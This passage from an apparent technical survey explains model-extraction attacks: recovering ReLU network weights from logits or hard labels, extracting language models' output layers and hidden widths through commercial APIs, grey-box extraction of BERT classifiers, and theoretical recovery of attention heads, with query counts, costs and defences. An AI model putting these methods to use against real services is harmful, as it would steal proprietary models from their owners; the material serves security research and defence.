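There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such a detector, but it can produce a milder obstacle, neurons that almost never switch on or off. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) reports such neurons in 20-layer networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and tested with random inputs. The rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth, so an attack that must observe every neuron switching would need exponentially many queries. Ito and colleagues avoid this by treating these neurons as permanently on or off. The recovered network matches the victim on almost all inputs, provided the attack also recovers what the permanently active neurons contribute.

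### Deep random networks

*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) proved a different kind of limit for statistical-query learners, which learn about the data only through approximate averages. Gradient descent is one such learner because each step averages over a batch of examples.

The victims in the proof have random, untrained weights. Each layer makes two similar inputs less similar, until their outputs are practically unrelated. As a result, the correlation between the network's output and any fixed guess about it shrinks exponentially with depth. An average over n examples has a random error of about 1/√n, so detecting a correlation of 0.001 takes about a million examples, and detecting one of 0.0001 takes about 100 million. The number of examples needed therefore grows exponentially with depth.

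Das and colleagues proved this for networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1. They conjectured it for ReLU networks, and their experiments support the conjecture. They generated 10 million examples from each of several random networks with 2 to 20 layers, and trained substitutes with the right architecture. The substitutes went from nearly perfect at small depths to no better than guessing at large ones. Making them wider or deeper than the victim didn't help.

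The bound is much less informative about a trained victim, because gradient descent has already learned the victim's function once, from the developer's data. On similar inputs, a substitute can often learn it again, as earlier experiments show. On inputs far from that data, training did little to determine the victim's behaviour, which may partly explain why fidelity on random pixels was only 60%. The bound also doesn't apply to attacks that compare individual outputs instead of averages. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) investigates such attacks in practice, by computing weights directly.

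### Who needs a faithful copy?

A thief who wants a working classifier can largely ignore the limit on how closely a substitute can copy its victim. The substitute that repeated only 21% of its victim's mistakes had 96.67% accuracy, while an exact copy would have had the victim's 93.61%. The substitute's ImageNet weights probably helped. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how closely a substitute's answers matched the victim's and how well the substitute performed.

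Fidelity matters more to an attacker who copies a model for reconnaissance. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) lists three attacks that benefit from it: adversarial examples, membership inference (determining whether a record was in the training data) and attribute inference (deducing private characteristics).

An attacker doesn't need an especially close copy to create adversarial examples, as Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind's model showed, but a more faithful copy should make more of them work. Membership inference depends on the victim's confidence on particular records, so it helps if the substitute reproduces the victim's scores as well as its labels. The most demanding goal is to inspect what the victim's internal layers have learned, which requires functional equivalence and so, in practice, computing the weights.

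## How many queries does it take to compute a network's weights from its outputs?

If a service returns very precise logits, an attacker can compute the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer using about 12 queries per parameter. Deeper networks take far more queries. In one experiment, the third hidden layer of a small digit classifier took about 160,000 queries per parameter. Newer attacks can recover small networks from hard labels alone, but the networks tested are much smaller than most commercial models.

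Having data from the victim's domain doesn't change these query budgets, because the attacker sends random or calculated inputs. Jagielski and colleagues got the same results on networks of equal size trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Linear models

Logistic regression is the easiest classifier to recover. For two classes, it multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds the results and a bias b, and turns the total into a probability p. An attacker who sees p can reverse the last step:

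ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The d weights and the bias are the only unknowns, and each query gives one linear equation in them. The attacker therefore needs d + 1 queries, with inputs chosen so that the equations are linearly independent.

Suppose a linear model with two features returns 0.622 for the input (0, 0), 0.924 for (1, 0) and 0.378 for (0, 1). The corresponding logits are 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives weights of 2 and −1. The same method takes 785 queries for a digit classifier with 784 input pixels. A ten-class version has 7,850 parameters but still takes 785 queries, because each answer contains ten scores. Tramèr and colleagues developed an attack of this kind for linear models in 2016, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*.

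One query can be enough if the service also returns a counterfactual explanation, meaning the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. In a linear model, the shortest path to the decision boundary runs parallel to the weights. For the input (1, 0) in the example, the nearest boundary point is (0, 0.5). The difference, (−1, 0.5), is proportional to the weights (2, −1), and the boundary point then determines the bias. The attacker can then predict every label the model would return, as long as the service measures the size of a change by straight-line distance.

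### One hidden layer in four steps

A hidden layer of ReLU neurons makes the output bend wherever a neuron switches on or off, so no single set of linear equations describes it. Jagielski and colleagues use the bends themselves to find the weights. Their attack has four steps, which also work on a victim with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) + 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) + 5

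The attacker knows that there are two hidden neurons and can see f for any input, but doesn't know any of the numbers in the formula.

The attacker finds critical points by moving along a straight line through the input space and looking for bends in the output. With x₂ fixed at 0, the output stays at 5 until x₁ reaches −1, then rises with a slope of 3 until x₁ reaches 3, and with a slope of 5 after that.

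To locate the second bend, the attacker measures the output and the slope at x₁ = 2 (14, with slope 3) and at x₁ = 5 (27, with slope 5). Two lines with these values and slopes meet at x₁ = 3, where the predicted output is 17. A query there returns 17, which confirms that the range contains a single bend. With more bends, the true output would almost always differ from the prediction, and the attacker would split the range and try again. This takes five queries, while a binary search would take one query for every bit of precision.

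**Recovering the weight ratios.** At the critical point (−1, 0), the first neuron switches and the second stays off. The slope changes by 3 in the x₁ direction and by 6 in the x₂ direction. Each change is the size of an incoming weight multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight. Dividing 6 by 3 cancels the outgoing weight and shows that the second incoming weight is twice the size of the first.

The signs of the two weights are still unknown, so the attacker changes x₁ and x₂ together. If the signs were the same, the slope would change by 9. It changes by 3, so the effects partly cancel and the signs are opposite. The weights are 1 and −2, up to a common factor. The neuron's total is zero at (−1, 0), so its bias is 1. The same measurements at (3, 0) give weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −3 for the second neuron.

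**The attacker then determines the overall sign.** These measurements can't distinguish x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 from its negative, −x₁ + 2x₂ − 1. Both switch at the same place and produce the same bend, but they are active on opposite sides of it. The attacker starts at (−1, 0) and moves by (1, −1), a direction that leaves the second neuron's total unchanged. The output rises from 5 to 14. Moving the other way leaves it at 5, so the neuron must be inactive there, and x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 is the correct version.

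**Solve for the last layer.** The attacker can now calculate both neurons' outputs for any input, which leaves a linear model with three unknowns. Three answers from the sign tests are enough to solve it. When both neurons are off, the output is 5, which is the final bias. When the first neuron outputs 3 and the second 0, the output is 14, so the first outgoing weight is 3. At the input (5, 1), from the second neuron's test, the neurons output 4 and 3 and the victim returns 23, so the second outgoing weight is 2.

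The sign test in this example follows *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, and Jagielski and colleagues use a similar one. Both tests rely on changing one neuron's value without changing the others, which generally requires the network to have at least as many inputs as neurons.

### Where the figure of 12 comes from

Jagielski and colleagues used about 150,000 queries to compute the weights of the small MNIST network, which has 16 hidden neurons. They used 2^20.2, or about 1.2 million, for a network with 128 hidden neurons and roughly 100,000 parameters. Both networks took 12 queries per parameter, as did the two sizes they tested in between.

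The ratio is constant because almost all the parameters are first-layer weights, and the attack measures two changes of slope for each of them, one to find its size and one to find its sign. A simple way to measure a change of slope uses four queries, two on each side of the bend, so the two measurements take eight queries per weight. The search for critical points adds few queries, since the number it needs depends on the number of neurons and hardly at all on the number of pixels. Jagielski and colleagues also show that no attack without other information can reduce the total number of queries by more than a constant factor, because each answer contains only a few numbers and there are d × h first-layer weights to find (for d inputs and h neurons).

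The recovered first-layer weights were correct to 23 bits on average. But about one slope measurement in 10,000 was wrong, and a single wrong weight also makes the neuron's bias wrong, which affects every input. This is probably why the copy of the 128-neuron network disagreed with the original on 2 of the 10,000 test images, while the smaller copies agreed with theirs on all of them. Training can correct much of this error.

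The later attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* uses more queries to avoid such errors. On a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output, it took less than an hour and about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. Its largest error in any weight was about one billionth, compared with 0.29 for the earlier attack.

Few attackers would want to steal networks this simple. The CIFAR-10 networks that Jagielski and colleagues tested had up to 1.6 million parameters, but their accuracy was only between 29% and 46%. Useful image classifiers have many more layers.

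### Why deeper networks take more queries

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* extended the attack to networks with two and three hidden layers, using an approach from cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. Like a neural network, a cipher alternates linear and nonlinear steps, and an attacker who can choose its inputs tries to work out the secret key from the outputs. Designers build ciphers to resist this kind of attack, but neural networks aren't trained to resist it.

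The attack recovers the first layer, accounts for its effect, and then repeats the process on the remaining layers. Later layers are harder to recover in several ways.

Bends now come from neurons in every layer, and the attacker has to pick out those from the first. A first-layer neuron switches along a flat surface in the input space, so the attacker computes the same weights at every point on it. A deeper neuron's surface changes direction wherever an earlier neuron switches, so two points on it usually give different weights. The attacker collects many bends and keeps only the results that repeat.

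The attacker also has less control over each neuron's inputs beyond the first layer. In the first layer, it can change one pixel at a time. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, and about half of those are zero at any point. A weight that multiplies zero has no effect on the output, so one bend reveals only some of a neuron's weights. The attacker has to find more bends for the same neuron until every neuron in the previous layer has been on at least once.

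Small errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about one in a million in the first layer becomes one in 10,000 in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. To prevent this, the attack uses the weights it has computed to predict where more bends should be, measures their true positions and corrects the weights.

Foerster and colleagues counted queries separately for each layer of trained digit classifiers. The table combines some of their results with those of the two earlier attacks.

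| What the attack recovered | Source | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, one hidden layer of 128 | Jagielski and colleagues | 100,000 | 1.2 million | 12 |
| Whole network, one hidden layer of 128 | *Cryptanalytic Extraction* | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 |
| Whole network, hidden layers of 40 and 20 | *Cryptanalytic Extraction* | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |
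| Whole network, two hidden layers of 20 | *Cryptanalytic Extraction* | 420 | 140,000 | 334 |
| Second of two hidden layers of 16 | Foerster and colleagues | 272 | 192,000 | 706 |
| Second of two hidden layers of 64 | Foerster and colleagues | 4,096 | 3.05 million | 745 |
| Second of three hidden layers of 16 | Foerster and colleagues | 272 | 9.7 million | 35,700 |
| Third of three hidden layers of 16 | Foerster and colleagues | 272 | 44 million | 162,000 |

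The figure of 12 doesn't apply to deeper networks, and no single figure replaces it. Luck also has a large effect. Foerster and colleagues attacked the second layer of the three-layer network four times, with different random choices each time. One attempt recovered every neuron in 54 seconds. The other three each took more than 1,000 seconds and got 4, 5 and 10 of the 16 neurons wrong. Extraction time could also differ ninefold between two networks with the same architecture but different training runs.

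Their hardest victim network had eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Recovering the first layer took 5.4 million queries and almost three hours, and the second took about eight minutes. After 36 hours, the attack had found 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer, and a separate attempt on the eighth layer had found none. Depth matters far more here than the number of parameters, since the whole network has 14,481, only about 14% more than the small MNIST network that Jagielski and colleagues recovered with 150,000 queries.

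Networks trained on real data are also harder to attack. Earlier tests mostly used networks trained on random numbers, and Foerster and colleagues recovered these much faster than digit classifiers of the same shape. Networks trained on images have many weights close to zero and many neurons that rarely switch on, so their bends are harder to find.

### From exponential to polynomial time

In 2020, the main obstacle was computing time rather than queries. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* needs a polynomial number of queries, which grows as a fixed power of the network's size, but its method for finding signs takes exponential time outside the simplest networks. The attacker can't change one deep neuron's value without changing the others, so it tries every combination of signs in a layer and checks which one is consistent with the bends it has collected. Each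 extra neuron doubles the number of combinations, from 1,024 for a layer of 10 neurons to about 10^77 for a layer of 256.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed this obstacle. Its main technique, the neuron wiggle, starts at a critical point of the target neuron. The attacker calculates a tiny change to the input that affects this neuron as strongly as possible and the others much less, then applies it in both directions. The output usually changes more in the direction that turns the neuron on, because ReLU blocks the neuron's effect in the other direction. Other neurons sometimes hide this difference, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes the majority result.

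Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested the search for signs on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.25 million parameters and 52% accuracy. Finding all the signs took about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. That time excludes computing the weight ratios, because they took the ratios as given and did not run that part of the attack.

Foerster and colleagues combined both parts of the attack and found that computing the weight ratios now takes nearly all the time. For the second layer of a network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, trying every combination of signs would take about two months. The neuron wiggle reduced this to 6.5 seconds, and their own version, which repeats the test 15 times instead of 200, reduced it to half a second. Computing the ratios for the same layer took 41 seconds. On a two-layer MNIST network with 16,721 parameters, their complete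 attack took 98 minutes, compared with at least 150 minutes for the earlier methods.

They also found that some signs stay uncertain however often the attacker repeats the test, usually because two neurons have very similar weights. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, five wrong signs in the second layer reduced the copy's accuracy, measured against the original model, to between 55% and 68%. Even one wrong sign makes it impossible to recover the next layer's weights correctly, so Foerster and colleagues attack the next layer once for each combination of the uncertain signs and keep the combination that produces no errors. No layer in their tests had more than 10 neurons with uncertain signs, which limits the combinations to 1,024.

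### Recovering weights from labels alone

If a service returns only labels, neither this attacker nor the generator attacks can measure slopes. But the attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle where a neuron switches on or off.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the service reveals only whether the output is above 17. The boundary follows the line x₁ − 2x₂ = 3 to (3, 0), then continues along 5x₁ − 4x₂ = 15. The corner at (3, 0) is a critical point of the second neuron, and the attacker can find it without seeing the number 17.

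Chen and colleagues presented the first attack of this kind in 2024, and it took exponential time. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues published one that they proved runs in polynomial time under certain assumptions. As Ito and colleagues describe it, the attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it reaches the boundary between the labels. It then follows the boundary in a straight line until it reaches a corner, and measures the directions of the two flat pieces that meet there. Corners that belong to the same neuron lie on one surface, and a few of them are enough to compute that neuron's weights, apart from their scale and overall sign.

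Finding the sign was again the hard part. Carlini and colleagues walked along the boundary in both directions from each corner to see which direction reached a change in a later layer first. They needed 100 to 1,000 corners per neuron. On trained networks, they tested this step with direct access to the victim's internal values, which a real attacker wouldn't have. They later ran a complete attack using only labels, but on a network they had constructed for the purpose.

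*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes the first complete attack on trained deep networks. The attack finds the signs from corners the attacker already has. Two flat pieces meet at each corner, and the target neuron is on along one and off along the other. Where it is on, its weights help determine the tilt of the piece, so the match between the weights and the tilt varies more across many corners on that side. The attacker can therefore identify the on side by comparing the two variances.

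About 50 corners per neuron are enough, and the calculation uses no further queries. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the calculation found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five. The older method found 337 from the same corners. Both methods started with the correct weight ratios, which makes the test easier than a real attack.

The complete attack worked on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. It recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always off, and the copies matched the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. That figure doesn't directly show how often they would match on pictures of digits or clothes.

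Each six-layer network required 400,000 corners. If the attacker measures the tilt of a flat piece with one search per pixel, as in the 2025 description, each corner takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 searches. At 40 queries per search, 400,000 corners would take about 25 billion queries. A more efficient search would lower this rough estimate, but recovering weights from hard labels clearly takes many queries, because each one returns so little information that the attacker needs dozens to locate a single point precisely.

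### Does the number of queries stay polynomial?

The polynomial-time claims assume that the attacker can find critical points for every neuron without an enormous search. That assumption fails in the 20-layer networks described earlier, where Ito and colleagues found in 2025 that the rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth. They also found that the number of critical points the attack located for a neuron was proportional to how often the neuron switched between random inputs, so a neuron that switches a thousandth as often as another takes about a thousand times as long to find.

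Missing a neuron that is always on distorts the weights the attacker computes for the next layer, but an attacker can safely miss one that is always off, because it contributes nothing. Collecting more corners reduces this error only up to a point.

Ito and colleagues' solution uses the fact that ReLU has no effect on a neuron that never switches off. Such a neuron passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so the attacker can treat its weights as part of the next layer's and recover the combination from that layer's corners. When several neurons are always on, their individual weights remain unknown, but the copy still gives the same answers as the victim unless an input unexpectedly switches one of them off. If each of k such neurons switches off on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the copy matches the victim on at least a fraction 1 − kε.

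The experimental results on both sides are compatible. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had already warned that neurons that almost never switch could make their attack fail. They found some neurons that were always off in their trained eight-layer network but none that were always on, and Ito and colleagues also found none that were always on in their networks of up to six hidden layers. The problem seems mild at the depths where anyone has completed an attack, and severe at 20 layers.

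Whether the polynomial claim holds also depends on what counts as success. Ito and colleagues' method avoids the exponential search, but only for an attacker who accepts a copy that is wrong on a tiny fraction of inputs instead of requiring functional equivalence. Their 2025 analysis also assumes that the attacker can locate corners without any numerical error, which becomes less realistic with every layer.

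Rarely active neurons also make weights harder to recover in shallower networks. Sometimes a neuron in one layer is never on at the points where a neuron in the next layer switches, so the weight between them has no visible effect there. According to Ito and colleagues' 2026 paper, this left gaps in a complete attack from logits that other researchers presented the same year, particularly in the deeper layers. Ito and colleagues fill these gaps by looking for the weight's effect one layer further on.

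### What the attacks need, and how a service can stop them

All these attacks on hidden layers assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, can send any input, and is attacking a network that uses ReLU or a similar activation function. The attacks that use logits also need the victim's full outputs, in practice at 64-bit precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* describes only the choice of activation function as fundamental, but the other conditions would rule out many commercial services today. For instance, measuring slopes near a bend may require changing a pixel by a millionth of its range, but a service that accepts ordinary 8-bit images allows only 256 values per pixel.

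Rounding the outputs is one of the simplest defences, but it does little to protect a linear model. The scores in the first example had only three decimals, and they still gave the weights to within about 0.005, because the attacker could change each feature by a whole unit. But an attacker measuring the slope near a bend has to take tiny steps so that no other neuron switches. With a step of 0.0001, a slope of 3 changes the output by 0.0003, and rounding to three decimals will usually hide the change. When it doesn't, the attacker sees a jump of 0.001 and computes a slope of 10.

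Random noise has a similar effect, although the attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. Foerster and colleagues report that a successful neuron wiggle typically changes the output by about one billionth. If the service adds noise of about 0.001 to every logit, which few ordinary customers would notice, the attacker must repeat each query about 10^12 times to reduce the average's error to one billionth, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of repetitions.

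*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* acknowledges that adding noise, returning only labels, or detecting the attack would each easily defeat its method. Jagielski and colleagues say much the same of theirs, and add that hiding the scores of some classes is enough. Hard-label attacks have since shown that a small network's weights can be recovered from labels alone. They probably weaken the case for rounding too, because the points where a rounded output jumps form a surface with the same kind of corners as a decision boundary, and an attacker could in principle follow it in the same way. Both defences would still make the attack much harder.

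The attack by Canales-Martínez and colleagues relies on critical points, which smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid don't have, and they say it can't be adapted to such functions. They also left transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, as an open problem. Text inputs add a further difficulty, because an attacker can replace a word but can't change it by a tiny amount to measure a slope.

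## Which weights of a language model can be recovered through its API?

Researchers have recovered the output layer of commercial language models through their APIs, up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix. Nobody appears to have recovered the layers below it this way. If a service returned every logit, the attack would take slightly more queries than the model's width, usually a few thousand. In 2024, services returned only a few tokens' probabilities at a time, which raised the number of queries to millions. Some newer models don't return token probabilities.

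### Why the output layer is exposed

A language model produces its logits in two stages. Most of its layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector, where h is the model's width. The output layer then multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · (hidden vector)

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. For any prompt, the model's 32,000 logits are a linear combination of the 4,096 columns of its output weight matrix W.

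In a toy model with four tokens and a width of two, the attacker sees only the logits in the last three columns, not the hidden vectors or W.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ran | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

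Each logit for the third prompt equals the second prompt's logit minus the first's. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns. The number of independent columns, or rank, is therefore 2, and the attacker can infer that this is the model's width.

The first two columns also give the attacker a version of the output layer, W · G, where G is a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The attacker can't work out G, because a model with output matrix W · G and every hidden vector multiplied by the inverse of G would return the same logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, prove that exact recovery of W is impossible for a standard transformer. For LLaMA 7B, W has 131 million entries and the corresponding G has 16.8 million.

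The output layer holds only about 2% of LLaMA 7B's parameters, and the attack reveals nothing about the individual layers that produce the hidden vector. An attacker could use the recovered layer in a substitute model but would still have to supply all the layers below it. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer, because the lower layers are nonlinear.

### From thousands of queries to millions

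When an API returns full logits, the attacker sends random prompts and collects the logit vectors as columns of a matrix until new columns stop increasing its rank. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this takes slightly more than 2,048 queries, and the attacker can recover the output layer from the same answers. LLaMA 7B would take just over 4,096 queries, or about one for every 32,000 parameters recovered. By comparison, extracting a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes 12 queries per parameter. The attack on LLaMA takes far fewer per parameter because each answer contains 32,000 numbers and the attacker only has to solve a linear problem.

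In practice, rounding errors mean that no column is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sharp drop in them. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and recovered the width to within one for five. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. After they chose the best G for the comparison, the typical error in the recovered weights was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

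They knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. Several returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the scores) for the few most likely tokens, and also offered a logit bias, a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. Together, these features revealed about four chosen logits per query, so the attacker had to assemble each column from many queries. For a vocabulary of l tokens, this gives roughly:

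- queries for the output layer = h × l / 4
- queries for the width alone = h × h / 4

Finding the width takes fewer queries than recovering the final layer's weights because the attacker needs only slightly more than h entries from each column to find the rank. OpenAI's ada model had a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the formulas give about 13 million queries for the weights and 260,000 for the width. Carlini and colleagues report fewer than 20 million for the weights and fewer than 2 million for the width.

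Recovering each logit takes more queries when the API returns less information. The best method used 0.25 queries per logit when the API returned log-probabilities for five tokens, 1 when it returned only the top token's log-probability, and 3.7 when it returned no log-probabilities.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that the company offered in January 2024. They extracted the full output layer only from ada and babbage, and estimated the cost of extracting it from the other three.

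| Model | Width | Queries for the width | Cost | Queries for the output layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | under 40 million | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | under 4 million (estimate) | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 |
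| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 |

The query estimate for babbage-002 is probably a misprint, since it is no larger than the estimate for the width alone, although the price is six times as high. Millions of queries could cost so little because OpenAI charged by the token and each query could be very short.

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same leak (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. They also showed that a single full set of outputs can identify the model that produced it, because each model's outputs are confined to their own small part of the space of possible outputs.

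OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing the logit bias, refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities, or adding noise. A provider can also make the width look larger by appending random numbers to the hidden vector and matching columns to W. In a test, this made GPT-2 Small's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

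Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the theft had little immediate practical value, though the width is a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. Their main point was that an attacker could compute even some of the exact weights of a deployed commercial model.

### What APIs reveal in late 2026

The 2024 prices are out of date because both the models and the APIs have changed. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, still documents both log-probabilities and logit bias. Log-probabilities are available for up to 20 tokens at each position, and the logit bias can range from −100 to 100, but support varies by model.

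According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings unless they turn the model's reasoning off. They can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore return no log-probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer found that two models from the previous generation, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, returned log-probabilities for one token but gave a server error for two or more.

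Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer later reported that requests for them to two preview models had suddenly begun to fail with a message that the feature was unsupported (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). Another reported that newer models lacked them but the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). These are individual reports, and neither company's restrictions are necessarily a defence against weight recovery.

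A list of 20 tokens reveals more than a list of five, but the 2024 attack also depends on controlling which tokens appear. Without that control, the attacker sees only a few entries in each column, at positions that vary between columns, and can't compute the rank directly. OpenAI says it applies the logit bias before the model picks a token but doesn't specify whether the bias also changes the returned log-probabilities, so it is unclear whether the attack would still work on the models that return them.

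### When the lower layers are public

An attacker who knows the hidden vectors can recover the last layer without the unknown matrix G. The attacker may know them when a developer builds a classifier on a public model such as BERT. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) studied target models with a public encoder, which turns text into a hidden vector, and a private classification layer.

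The attacker runs the public encoder on a sentence to get its hidden vector, then sends the same sentence to the victim. With two classes, the attack then works as it does on logistic regression, with the hidden vector in place of the pixels. BERT-base has a width of 768, so 769 queries are enough to find the weights and the bias. Ordinary sentences work because the attacker needs to know the hidden vectors but doesn't need to choose them.

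If the developer trained only the last layer and left the encoder frozen, the copy agreed with the victim on every validation input. This took 769 queries for the sentiment task SST-2 and about twice the encoder's width for MNLI, which has three classes. But an attacker would gain little from copying these victims, because they were much less accurate than models whose encoder was also trained. With BERT-base, accuracy was 75% rather than 91% on SST-2, and 43% rather than 83% on MNLI, where guessing gives 33%.

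That extra training also weakens the attack, because the public encoder no longer produces the same hidden vectors as the victim. Agreement fell to 83% on SST-2 with 1,821 queries, and to 44% on MNLI with 3,456. Krishna and colleagues' prediction-only attack scored about 10 points higher on SST-2, but it used 67,349 queries.

In-domain data help here, although they make no difference when an attacker computes the weights of a ReLU network. With 1,536 queries against the fully trained SST-2 victim, real sentences from the task gave 81% agreement, compared with 63% for random strings. This is probably because the attacker is fitting a layer to slightly wrong hidden vectors, and the fit is best on text like the queries used to make it.

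Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They first trained a substitute on the victim's answers, which brought its encoder closer to the victim's, and then solved for a new last layer using the same answers, so the second step needed no extra queries. With a query budget equal to a tenth of the victim's training set (6,734 to 39,270 queries), the second step improved accuracy in 16 of 18 combinations of model and task, by up to 3 percentage points. With only 1,024 or 1,536 queries, it often lowered accuracy, in one case from 90.1% to 81.1%.

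### How far the theory of attention reaches

Attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, are among a transformer's main components below the output layer. Theorists have recently worked out how many queries it takes to recover an attention head in isolation. In the simplest version, each token is a vector x of d numbers, and the attacker tries to recover a d × d matrix A and a vector v. The head gives token i the score xᵢᵀ A x_N, where x_N is the last token. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values xᵢᵀ v.

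Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, recover a single attention head using inputs of one or two tokens. Take d = 1, so that tokens, A and v are all plain numbers. A single token gets all the attention, so if the input 1 returns 2, then v is 2. Suppose the input (2, 1) returns 3.5. The two tokens have values of 4 and 2, so the first must have an attention weight of 0.75. Their scores, 2A and A, therefore differ by ln(0.75 / 0.25), so A is about 1.1.

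If each token is represented by d numbers, recovering the vector v takes d queries and recovering the matrix A takes d², or one query per parameter. At a width of 4,096, A would take about 16.8 million queries. In the heads of real models, A usually has a low rank r, and the number of queries then grows with r × d instead of d². Bhattamishra and colleagues give 128 as a typical value of r at this width.

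Several heads are harder because the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs. If two heads have the same A, no query can separate their v vectors, so the attacker can recover only the total. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover the rest. They send one altered token followed by m copies of another, and subtract the output for the unaltered token alone. With H heads, the result is

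R(m) = Σ c_h r_h / (m + r_h)

As m grows, each head's attention to the altered token falls at a rate that depends on that head's r_h. Measuring R for 2H values of m is enough to find every r_h and c_h. Kim and Kim repeat this for 2d² − 1 pairs of vectors. Some of the pairs include sums, which show which results belong to the same head. One extra query for a single token brings the total to 4Hd² − 2H + 1, or about four queries per parameter. Eight heads with d = 128 have 132,096 parameters and take 524,273 queries.

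Both papers extend their methods to a one-layer transformer, in which a ReLU network follows the attention. The attacker can cancel the ReLU by querying again with the sign of every input reversed and subtracting the two outputs, so each measurement of the attention takes two queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a method for learning the ReLU network. Kim and Kim provide one that works under extra conditions, but they prove only that it finishes after a finite number of queries.

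The setting of these results is still far from that of a commercial model. They cover one layer, while a large language model has dozens. The attacker must also be able to send any vector of real numbers, but a text service accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The exact results also assume unrounded answers. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that recovery of a single head can tolerate small errors, but recovery of several heads is much more sensitive to them. Kim and Kim recovered every head in their tests when the answers had 180 digits. When they rounded the answers to ordinary 64-bit precision, their method succeeded in 99 of 100 runs with two heads and d = 3, in one of 100 with four heads, and in none with eight.

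## What does it cost to read weights from hardware instead?

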